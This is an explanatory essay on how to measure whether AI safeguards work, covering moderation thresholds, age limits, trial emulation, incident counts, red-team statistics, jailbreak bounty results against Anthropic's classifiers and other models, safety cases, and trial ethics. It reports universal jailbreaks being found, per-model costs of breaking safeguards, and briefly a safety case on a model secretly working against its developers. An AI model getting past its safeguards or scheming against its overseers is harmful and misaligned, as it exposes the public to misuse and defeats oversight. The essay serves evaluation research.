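Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowers later rule-breaking by 0.06 comments per person. Deletion must then lower later rule-breaking by 0.12 comments per person among the people whose comments were deleted because of the threshold.

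For people without a recent violation, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.117 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.151). People just below the threshold had 0.23 such comments on average, so deletion cut the number by about half. It also reduced the total number of comments and posts people wrote by 4.55, from an average of about 13. A rough calculation suggests that rule-breaking per comment fell by about a quarter, and that the rest of the drop came from people posting less.

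The effect on rule-breaking was still present after four weeks. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on posting wore off, but the evidence is weak because the interval at four weeks runs from 10 fewer comments to 6 more.

In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also led to 0.88 fewer rule-breaking comments from people other than the original commenter. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads, and no clear effect of hiding comments at all.

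They checked the design by repeating the analysis on users' behaviour before each comment, which deleting the comment couldn't have changed, and found no significant differences. They also found no sign of people wording comments to score just below the threshold. The outcome measure is less reliable because it counts only what Facebook's systems acted on, so someone who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have improved.

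The study compares deleting a comment with hiding it, not with doing nothing, because comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden. Its result also applies only near the threshold. Facebook left up no nearly identical comment to compare with a blatant threat that scores 0.99, and a person who writes blatant threats may react to a warning differently from a person whose joke went too far. The result is useful for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly, but it can't show what would happen if Facebook switched the filter off.

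The design also misses another kind of effect. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a threshold can change how people behave whether or not they end up above it. If everyone on Facebook writes more carefully because they know the filter exists, people on both sides of the threshold are careful, and comparing them shows none of the benefit.

A chatbot company could use this method wherever a score above a threshold triggers a safeguard, such as a crisis-line message. It would have to store the scores, including those of user messages just below the threshold. It would learn how the safeguard affects people whose messages were ambiguous, but little about how it affects those in the most obvious danger.

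### Character.AI's age limit

An age limit is also a threshold. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether this reduced harm.

The published evidence is mostly about how people felt. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collected teenagers' accounts of companion apps. One wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age limit shut them out. Another described a chatbot that kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. These accounts suggest that age limits can both harm and protect teenagers, but they don't show how common either effect is. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026)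 linked public reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available at the time. Because it did not follow individual users, lower ratings after an update could mean that the same people had become unhappier or that unhappy people had started writing reviews.

A researcher with the company's data could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, before and after the ban. But people can cross this threshold by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes how easy it is to sign up with a false age, and reports anecdotes of young people still getting access. A sudden surplus of users who say they are exactly 18 would be a warning sign. Using the ages people gave before the announcement would avoid some of these false ages, but not those given earlier.

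A study using national health records wouldn't rely on the ages that users gave, but most teenagers in those records never used the app. If 5% of 17-year-olds used it, and the ban cut their risk of self-harm by a fifth, the rate among all 17-year-olds would fall by about 1%, which would be very hard to detect.

### Emulating the suicide trial from stored logs

Researchers reanalysed the nurses' hormone data using target trial emulation, a method that could also be applied to chatbot logs. OpenAI could use it to imitate a trial of its October 2025 update. The update became the default on October 3 and replaced a version from August 15, which leaves few choices for the comparison.

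| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults whose message a detector flags for signs of suicidal planning or intent, with no flag in the previous 60 days |
| Time zero | The moment of the flagged message |
| Updated group | People flagged from October 3 to 22 |
| Comparison group | People flagged from August 15 to September 3 |
| Follow-up | 30 days, including for people who stop using ChatGPT |
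| Outcome | Clicks on a crisis-line link |

The comparison group can include only people flagged by September 3, because anyone flagged later would get the update before their 30 days were over. A 90-day study is impossible because the August version was the default for only 49 days.

OpenAI could adjust for how serious the flagged message was, the user's age and how much they had used ChatGPT before, but not for the start of the school year or the routing system it began testing in September. The comparison would be better if the update had reached some users earlier than others, because OpenAI could then compare people with and without the update who were flagged on the same day.

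Choosing the wrong start date for follow-up would cause a much bigger error. Suppose that 10,000 people get their first flag on September 3 and that the update has no effect. During the next 30 days, 100 of them come to harm. On October 3, 80% of the other 9,900 open ChatGPT and get the update, and the rest stay away. Another 100 people come to harm over the following two months, at the same rate in both groups. An analyst follows everyone from September 3 and counts people as updated if they used the new version before coming to harm.

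| Group, as the analyst counts it | Users | Harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the update | 7,920 | 80 | 1.0% |
| Didn't use the update | 2,080 | 120 | 5.8% |

A useless update appears to cut the risk by more than 80%. To count as updated, a person had to get through September unharmed, so all of September's harm is counted in the other group. Epidemiologists call that guaranteed safe period immortal time. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from ovarian cancer, in which an analysis with this flaw gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 for a chemotherapy, as if it nearly halved the risk. An emulated trial on the same question gave 1.12. The paper also cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned start times.

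When people switch on a safeguard themselves, those who never do have no obvious start date for follow-up. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* suggests matching each person who switches it on with an eligible person who hasn't done so by that day, and following both from then.

Sometimes nobody can tell at time zero which group a person belongs to. Suppose a company wants to compare flagged users who add an emergency contact within a week of the flag with those who never add one. Hansford and colleagues describe a method in which the analyst puts a copy of each person in both groups and drops a copy once the person's behaviour no longer fits its group. The analyst then gives extra weight to the remaining copies of similar people to make up for the dropped ones.

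### Outcomes that the safeguard can't affect

Researchers can check any of these designs with a negative control, which is an outcome that the safeguard can't change. In a study of hormones and the heart, for example, pneumonia can be the negative control. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) add in *Negative controls and how to use them* that the negative control must be open to the same biases as the outcome researchers care about.

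For the October update, one candidate is the share of new users whose first message the detector flags. The model can't affect what people type before it replies, but a change in the user base or in the detector would affect this share. If the share rose by half between August and October, the two groups in the emulation would probably not be comparable.

Hospital visits for appendicitis would be a worse choice because they have little to do with how distressed people are, and differences in distress are the main worry here. A chatbot's replies about suicide shouldn't affect these visits, though, and the visits might help reveal errors in how researchers had linked accounts to medical records.

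Passing such a check doesn't prove that a comparison is fair. *Negative controls* warns that two biases can cancel out. For example, more people in crisis might join ChatGPT just as the detector becomes stricter, leaving the share of flagged first messages unchanged. The paper also warns that a check can fail for reasons other than confounding. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what result would count as passing, because researchers may otherwise be tempted to explain away an unwelcome result.

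### Incident reports

News stories, lawsuits and public databases of AI incidents are often the first evidence that a safeguard has failed. A single transcript can show that a failure is possible and suggest how it happened. But a count of incidents can't show how often failures happen, because it combines three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

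OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and NPR later gave a figure of 900 million. If the risk to each user and the share of harms reported had stayed the same, incident reports would have risen by 80%. A safeguard that cut the risk by a third would still have left 20% more reports than before. Publicity can also increase reports, because families and journalists are more likely to connect a death with a chatbot after a well-known lawsuit.

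Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis of one day in early January, in which Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. This count conveys the scale of the harm, which a regulator may need to know first. It doesn't measure the chance that a request for such an image succeeds, which is what a filter is supposed to reduce. If a paywall on X cut image requests by 90%, the count would fall by about 90% even if Grok still granted every remaining request.

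To turn a count into a rate, a company has to publish the number of relevant uses over the same period.

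## What if the harm is too rare to count, or comes from people who adapt?

Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable, but researchers still need to observe enough harm to detect a difference between them. For very rare harms, even a company with hundreds of millions of users may struggle to observe enough cases. When the harm comes from a few determined attackers, adding more ordinary users doesn't help, so developers pay people to attack the safeguard and base their argument on what those people manage to do.

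### The size of trial that a rare harm requires

The sample-size formula from the Active Site trial gets simpler when both rates are small. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the rate of harm without the safeguard, p₁ is the rate with it, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If a harm affects one user in 10,000 and the safeguard halves it, the trial needs about 470,000 users per group. If the harm affects one in a million, it needs about 47 million. If the safeguard prevents only a fifth of the one-in-10,000 harm, the trial needs about 3.5 million users per group.

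If a safeguard halves a rare harm, about 70 people in a trial of this size will be harmed, roughly 47 in the comparison group and 24 in the group with the safeguard. The rarity of the harm only determines how many users the company has to include to reach those 70 cases.

### Enrolling only the people at risk

A company that knows which users are at risk can follow only those users. Suppose the one-in-10,000 harm falls entirely on the 0.15% of users who, OpenAI estimates, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The rate among them is then 6.7%, and the safeguard cuts it to 3.3%. By the full formula, about 670 flagged users per group are enough.

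Finding 670 flagged users still requires screening about 445,000 ordinary users, though, which is only 5% fewer than before, because the trial needs nearly as many cases of harm as it did without the detector and those cases come from the same traffic. The detector does reduce the number of people to follow up. Researchers can survey 1,340 people and ask for their hospital records, which they could hardly do for 940,000.

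This suits ChatGPT, which has far more traffic than the trial needs. A chatbot with 100,000 weekly users would have only about 150 eligible users a week. The figures are also based on a perfect detector. If the detector caught only 64% of the people at risk, as Koko's classifiers did with crisis posts, the company would need about 700,000 users per group.

### When a test finds no failures

Offline tests of rare failures often produce none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tries in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three: after n tries without a failure, the rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 3,000 tries without a failure suggest a rate below one in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes 3 million.

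*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates such bounds for eight published safety test sets. A run with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 174. The largest set, with 2,100 questions, lowers the bound to one in 701.

Even these bounds hold only if the prompts are independent and resemble what the model will face in use. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Under Kaur's correction, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

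### When a clean test outweighs a failure

Kaur also asks how far a test result should change anyone's mind. Take two possibilities: a dangerous model that fails at rate p, and an acceptable one that fails half as often. To get the new odds that the model is dangerous, multiply the old odds by how likely the result is under the first possibility, divided by how likely it is under the second. For n prompts without a failure, that ratio is:

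[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The table applies Kaur's formulas to a test of 520 prompts.

| Failure rate if dangerous | No failures shifts the odds | One failure shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 1 in 500 | 1.7 times towards acceptable | 1.2 times towards dangerous |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards dangerous |
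| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.9 times towards dangerous |

Kaur concludes that a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure when the dangerous rate is above about one in 750, and weaker evidence below that. The arithmetic is right, but Kaur's main example, a dangerous rate of one in 100, is a little misleading. At that rate, a dangerous model would fail about five of the 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three, so a single failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable, though weaker evidence than no failures. Only when the dangerous rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375 does a single failure suggest that the model is dangerous while a clean test more strongly suggests that it is acceptable.

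Rare harms are hard to rule out by testing. Shifting the odds tenfold towards safety takes 458 prompts with no harmful response when the dangerous rate is one in 100, about 46,000 when it is one in 10,000, and about 460,000 when it is one in 100,000. Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger test sets for the rarest harms and rely on other evidence.

All of this concerns how often a model fails, but for some harms it matters more whether anyone can make it fail at all. One reproduced failure is nearly enough to show that someone can, whereas a test that finds no failures is almost no evidence that nobody can. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a single verified case in which a model provides usable help with a chemical weapon. That may be reason enough to restrict access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen.

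### Why randomising users says little about attackers

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, breaks down the expected harm from misuse like this:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

It adds that the chance of an attempt can change in response to the system and its controls, so a result holds only for the version and amount of effort tested. All three of these quantities would be hard to measure in a trial that randomises users.

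Very few users are attackers. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's users are seriously trying to build a weapon, and a trial puts ten in each group. Two succeed, both without the safeguard. If the safeguard did nothing, chance would still put both successes in the same group 47% of the time, even if the trial included another hundred million ordinary users.

Attackers can also switch groups. Someone blocked by the safeguard can open more accounts, and if each has an even chance of landing in the unguarded group, five new accounts give a 97% chance that at least one does. People who find a way round the safeguard can post it online, where others in the guarded group can use it. Randomising whole regions wouldn't contain this interference, because methods spread across regions.

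Attackers learn how a filter works, so one that stops 95% of attempts in its first month may stop far fewer in its sixth. A safeguard for people in distress mostly doesn't have this problem, because few of them are trying to get around it.

### Paying people to break a safeguard

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all dangerous requests in some area. Developers look for these by red-teaming, which means having people or software attack the system under controlled conditions and report which attacks succeed.

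Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters for weapons-related content that it ran in shadow mode to measure their burden on ordinary users. The first kind of evidence comes from a fixed set of 10,000 attack prompts, which Anthropic generated and ran against Claude with and without the filters. The filters reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

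The filters stopped most of these attacks, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would be slightly better than even. Real attempts aren't independent, because some people will keep failing for the same reason while others will learn from each refusal.

To see what persistent people can do, the company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get an early prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with a single method. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic put an updated version online for a week. It held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The serious participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total.

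The public test doesn't quite show that the first result was luck, because the prototype was stricter than the updated version and refused too many harmless requests. The public test was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because an automatic grader told people when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't repair the filters during the week. Still, a developer who saw testers fail for 3,000 hours and concluded that nobody would find a universal jailbreak in the next 3,700 would have been wrong about the updated version.

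Later versions did better. Cunningham and colleagues counted serious bypasses, which got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and universal bypasses, which got detailed answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Universal bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found fewer serious bypasses than in the older design. The production version may well be much stronger, but these counts alone don't establish it, because the older design faced 3.5 times as many attempts. If the two systems were equally hard to break and every attempt were independent, a gap at least this large in serious bypasses would occur about 15% of the time, and all four universal bypasses would be found in the older design about 37% of the time.

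Treating the attempts as independent also overstates the evidence for the safety measure. Kaur explains that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial. The number of independent trials is therefore closer to the number of separate campaigns, so we can't apply the rule of three to 198,000 attempts and conclude that fewer than one in 66,000 produces a universal jailbreak.

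How reassuring a failed attack campaign is depends on how the same attackers would have fared against a weaker system. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is strong rise by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, its failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore wants developers to test their attackers on a model known to be vulnerable, and says that almost none report doing so. Anthropic's testers found universal jailbreaks in its older design, which provides a rough check of this kind.

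Different attackers can also get different results. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts against a version between the two in the table and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, to keep the estimates cautious. That helps, but the testers may still have less time or motivation than a real attacker.

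Attack tests are better at showing that a safeguard makes attacks harder than at showing that nobody can get through. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found ways past every leading model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and over six months the time needed to get past some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Hours of effort are therefore a useful outcome, as long as developers measure them separately for each kind of harm.

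### Attackers who switch to another model

A safeguard that takes an attacker many hours to break may still prevent little harm if the attacker can get the same help from another model in minutes. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every area tested, and that breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. It warns that this result doesn't certify that either model is safe, and that a skilled attacker would do better than its automated tools.

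Newer models still differ in how reliably their safeguards block attempts to get past them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026.

FAR.AI argues that a refused attacker will probably try several models, so overall security depends on the least protected ones within reach. This is plausible, but neither organisation measured how many people switch models. The least protected model also has to be capable enough to help. If only the best-guarded model can do a dangerous task, its safeguard matters a great deal even if the others break easily.

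This comparison mattered in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The company says internal and external testers had already attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By June 12, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities it was not supposed to identify. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the safeguard's failure gave attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models.

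Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of such bypasses. A bypass gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have. On this scale, getting a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then, but would be harmless today. By the same logic, an unchanged safeguard can become useless if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protection.

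Comparing total harm with and without a safeguard, including harm from attackers who switch to another model, is the right way to estimate what that one safeguard prevents. But this comparison can mislead when every company relies on it. Suppose two equally capable models are both unguarded. Each company can correctly say that guarding only its own model would prevent nothing, because attackers would use the other one, yet guarding both might prevent most of the harm.

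### Chaining the evidence into a safety case

Attack tests measure how hard a safeguard is to evade, but a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much harm to expect. A safety case is an attempt to work out the expected harm from the test results. Following a British military standard, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

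Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical developer. Its top claim is that a guarded AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above a set limit. Testers first try to get answers to a representative list of dangerous requests, and the developer records how many they get per hour of effort. Those results go into a model of the yearly risk:

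risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the risk with the guarded assistant, then subtracts the risk with no assistant.

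In this model, a safeguard works by wasting attackers' time. If an attack takes six months with an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards for the same requests adds 12 months, many people will give up before the 18 months are over. As an invented example, suppose 100 people try each year, and a tenth of those who put in the required time succeed.

| Situation | Months needed | Share willing to spend that long | Successes per year |
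|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 24 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Unguarded assistant | 6 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Guarded assistant | 18 | 3% | 0.3 |
| Guarded, but an easy bypass is public | 7 | 17% | 1.7 |

The unguarded assistant adds 1.8 successful attacks a year, and the guarded one adds 0.1. The last row shows why the developer can't rely on a test done before release. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer keeps testing after release, looks for new bypasses, and repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the risk is heading for the limit. A month is soon enough in their simulation, where a universal jailbreak that appears overnight takes three months to push the risk over the limit because attacks take time to carry out.

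This improves on quoting a success rate of 4.4% without explaining what it means. It shows which quantities matter, and anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and see the result.

### Testing the weakest premises

The least certain inputs are the number of attackers and how long they would persist, which the developer estimates by asking experts. If 6% rather than 3% of attackers in the example above would persist for 18 months, the guarded assistant allows 0.6 successes a year, and the risk it adds quadruples from 0.1 to 0.4. An expert probably couldn't tell 3% from 6%, because researchers can't survey people who are planning such attacks.

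The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, whereas *R-BED* expects that number to change in response to the system. A capable assistant might tempt people who would never have tried alone. If this doubled the number of attempts, the guarded assistant would again allow 0.6 successes a year. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms.

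Another premise is that the testers are, on average, more competent than individual attackers, whom the safety case defines as novices with less than $30,000. This is plausible, but the best attacker may matter more than the average one. In Anthropic's public test, hundreds of serious participants failed and one person's universal jailbreak worked. Once such a method is public, a novice can use it without skill. Continuous testing is meant to deal with this, but it only works if the developer learns of the method. According to a 2025 report, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. That should catch advertised methods, but probably not one that an attacker keeps private.

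The one-month response looks achievable, at least for a known bypass. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after suspending it, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover variations that people might try next. And a repair within a month comes too late if the damage takes only days. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving attacks to future work.

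The gap between the first two rows of the table depends on how much AI helps in the first place. Trials like Active Site's are the best evidence for this, but that one was too small for a precise estimate.

A safety case can still succeed despite uncertainty like this if the developer states it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that developers in safety-critical industries have to document what they did about each remaining risk, and a named person or organisation has to decide whether to accept it. AI companies don't always do this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a case arguing that a model couldn't secretly work against its developers. The reviewers found no analysis of how confident the company was in its claims. They also found unresolved objections that the company considered important, and concluded that nobody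 could accept the remaining risk on that basis.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

The final estimate for a catastrophe without precedent can't be checked against past cases. Suppose four years pass without an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands. By the rule of three, the rate is probably below 0.75 attacks a year, but that limit is too high to be reassuring. If safeguards had cut the risk from one attack in ten years to one in a hundred, the chance of four years without an attack would have risen from 67% to 96%. Four such years therefore raise the odds that the safeguards worked by a factor of only 1.4.

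Hours of attack effort are a more troubling surrogate measure than irregular heartbeats were, because doctors could at least count deaths. A developer can measure how long testers take to break a filter and how quickly staff repair it, but not how many attacks the filter prevented or how many attackers went elsewhere.

A claim that a safeguard cuts successful attacks by some percentage is easier to support than a claim that the risk is below an absolute limit, which also depends on the number of attempts and the damage from each. In the example, the guarded assistant allows 85% fewer successes than the unguarded one whatever those two values are, provided the safeguard doesn't change them. Both claims depend on the guess about attackers' patience.

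Developers could at least try the method on a crime that happens often enough to count, such as online fraud. They would forecast how much a new safeguard will reduce it, register the forecast, and compare it with what happens. A failed forecast would be a good reason to distrust the same method for weapons. A successful one would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a fraudster can profit from an afternoon's work, and we can learn little from how long fraudsters persist about someone prepared to spend 18 months on a weapon.

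## Can safeguards be withheld, and can trials keep up with new models?

When a harm is common enough to measure, a randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether a safeguard reduces it. But the trial withholds the safeguard from some people even though its developer presumably thinks it works, and the model may be out of date before the results arrive. Both objections are much stronger for some safeguards than for others.

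### The objection and the reply from equipoise

Suppose OpenAI had withheld its October 2025 update from half of the suicidal users it detected. If the update works, some users in that half would have come to harm that the company could have prevented. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes a more general complaint, that randomisation treats equal people unequally. In trials that gave money to some poor households and not to others, some people in the control groups resented this.

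A trial is usually considered acceptable in equipoise, when there is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, because the researchers then aren't knowingly giving anyone the worse one. But it is hard to decide whose uncertainty counts. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that hardly any trial could start if each researcher had to be perfectly undecided, because people test new treatments that they think might be better. Freedman proposed judging uncertainty across the whole expert community instead. A researcher may favour the new treatment, as long as competent colleagues favour the old one and the trial could realistically settle the disagreement.

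*Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023) makes this more precise by considering how confident each expert is, from 0 to 100%, that the new treatment is better. A trial is acceptable only if at least a reasonable minority of experts falls on each side of 50% and the trial would produce useful knowledge. If all the experts are near 50% because good evidence already shows that the treatments are equivalent, a trial wrongs nobody but wastes resources.

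### A new safeguard against the existing one

In a trial of the October update, everyone would have kept at least the protection they already had. Whether there was equipoise depends on what we ask the experts. Few experts would have said the old model gave better replies, but they would have been less sure which model led to fewer suicide attempts, since referrals might put some people off.

But under London and colleagues' test, uncertainty alone doesn't make a trial acceptable. If every suicide-prevention expert had put the chance that the update was better at 70%, none of them would have been sure, but the trial would still have been unacceptable because they would all have favoured the update.

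This result is uncomfortable because doctors were also confident about the arrhythmia drugs until a trial proved them wrong. Experts who know this history should probably be less confident in a safeguard when the only evidence for it is that replies score better. A company could ask outside experts for their estimates before a trial and publish them.

Random assignment is also justified when a company can't give everyone the safeguard at once, because somebody has to wait and a lottery is a fair way to decide who. Staggered rollouts in random order rely on this justification, which applies only if the delay is unavoidable. If a company can release an update to everyone within days, a three-month wait would serve only the trial and would need equipoise to justify it.

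### A safeguard against nothing

*Duty and healing*, an account of Freedman's work, explains that equipoise rules out a placebo group when a proven treatment exists. By the same rule, a company shouldn't compare a new crisis message with no protection if the existing protection is known to work. It can keep the existing protection for all users and add the new message for half of them, much as Koko gave both of its groups the list of crisis services.

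It is easier to defend comparing a safeguard with no safeguard when none has good evidence behind it. The browser extension that warned people about flattering chatbots had no clear benefit, so a reasonable expert could doubt that people are better off with it.

Weapons filters are different because they mainly protect people outside the trial. Switching off a filter for half of a chatbot's users could endanger people who have never used the chatbot, and the users can't consent on their behalf. Such a trial would also produce little knowledge, because it would reveal almost nothing about determined attackers.

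### A safeguard with known costs

Equipoise is most plausible when a safeguard has obvious drawbacks. For example, a stricter model might cut conversations about suicide short and refer people to a crisis line sooner. This may prevent some attempts, but it also turns away people who only wanted to talk. Experts could reasonably favour either version, and a trial could measure both effects.

A trial is less useful if experts agree on the facts but disagree about values. Suppose they all accept that a filter wrongly refuses one harmless biology question in 2,000 and prevents a very small number of attacks. Some will think this worthwhile and others won't, and more data may not change anyone's mind. Before a trial starts, its designers should therefore say how many wrongful refusals they would accept for a given reduction in harm.

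### A medical developer's view

*Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (Joselowitz, 2026) describes how the company Ufonia tests Dora, a voice agent that phones patients before and after operations. Joselowitz says that deliberately assigning patients to a worse version is unacceptable and often illegal. Withdrawing a faulty version doesn't take back advice that a patient has already heard. Ufonia therefore tests Dora on simulated patients, then in user tests, then with real patients under clinicians' supervision, and allows it more independence as the evidence builds up.

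The rule against giving patients a worse version is sound, but it applies only when the developer has good reason to think one version is worse. It allows a trial in equipoise, when it is unclear which version is better, and Joselowitz doesn't reject all randomisation. Ufonia's stages are a sensible way to remove versions with known faults before a trial, but they can't replace the trial because, without a comparison group, they don't show whether patients do better with a safeguard than without it.

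### Safeguards that might not need a trial

In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for one. The joke's serious point is that some measures work so obviously that a trial would be pointless and cruel.

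People compare practices to parachutes even when the benefit is much smaller or less certain. Of 35 medical practices that researchers had likened to parachutes in print, 22 had been the subject of randomised trials, some of them unfinished. The trials supported six of the practices, rejected five and gave mixed results for another five. Where the size of the benefit was available, the successful practices lowered the risk of a bad outcome by only 11 to 31 percentage points, while a parachute lowers the risk of death from nearly 100% to about one in 100,000. Some of the 13 untested practices, such as mechanical ventilation for injured lungs, may be better analogies.

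An AI safeguard, like a parachute, doesn't need a control group if the harm is almost certain without it, almost impossible with it, and easy to see. Stopping an image generator from undressing people in photographs comes close to meeting these conditions, since the image is much of the harm. The October update is far from meeting them, because most suicidal users won't attempt suicide with either version.

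In the satirical trial *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), researchers randomly gave 23 people a parachute or an empty backpack before they jumped from aircraft parked on the ground. Nobody in either group was hurt. When people already believe in a measure, a trial may attract only participants who don't need it. An AI company could make the same mistake by excluding everyone in acute crisis, finding no difference, and concluding that the safeguard doesn't matter.

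### Why people object to experiments

A company may worry more about how a trial would look than about equipoise. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), people judged imaginary decisions, such as whether a hospital should remind doctors about safety with posters, with badges, or with a test of one against the other. They tended to rate the test as less appropriate than choosing either policy for everyone. The research covered 16 studies and 5,873 participants, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*.

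Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. An experiment that randomly serves each diner one or the other is objectionable to 60% of them, even if nobody minds experiments. A fair test compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like least. When Dietvorst and colleagues approximated this comparison for seven of the original scenarios, the aversion disappeared.

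Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was below the average rating of people's least favourite policy. This supports the original claim, but the experiment's average rating was still slightly above neutral in every scenario, and 37% of people ranked it best.

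It remains unclear how general the aversion is. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, found it in 28 to 57% of respondents, depending on the scenario and on whether they were clinicians or laypeople. Another team reproduced the original result but didn't consistently find aversion in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team had changed too many things at once for anyone to know why the results differed. All these studies used hypothetical decisions, so they don't show how many users would leave a chatbot because of a trial.

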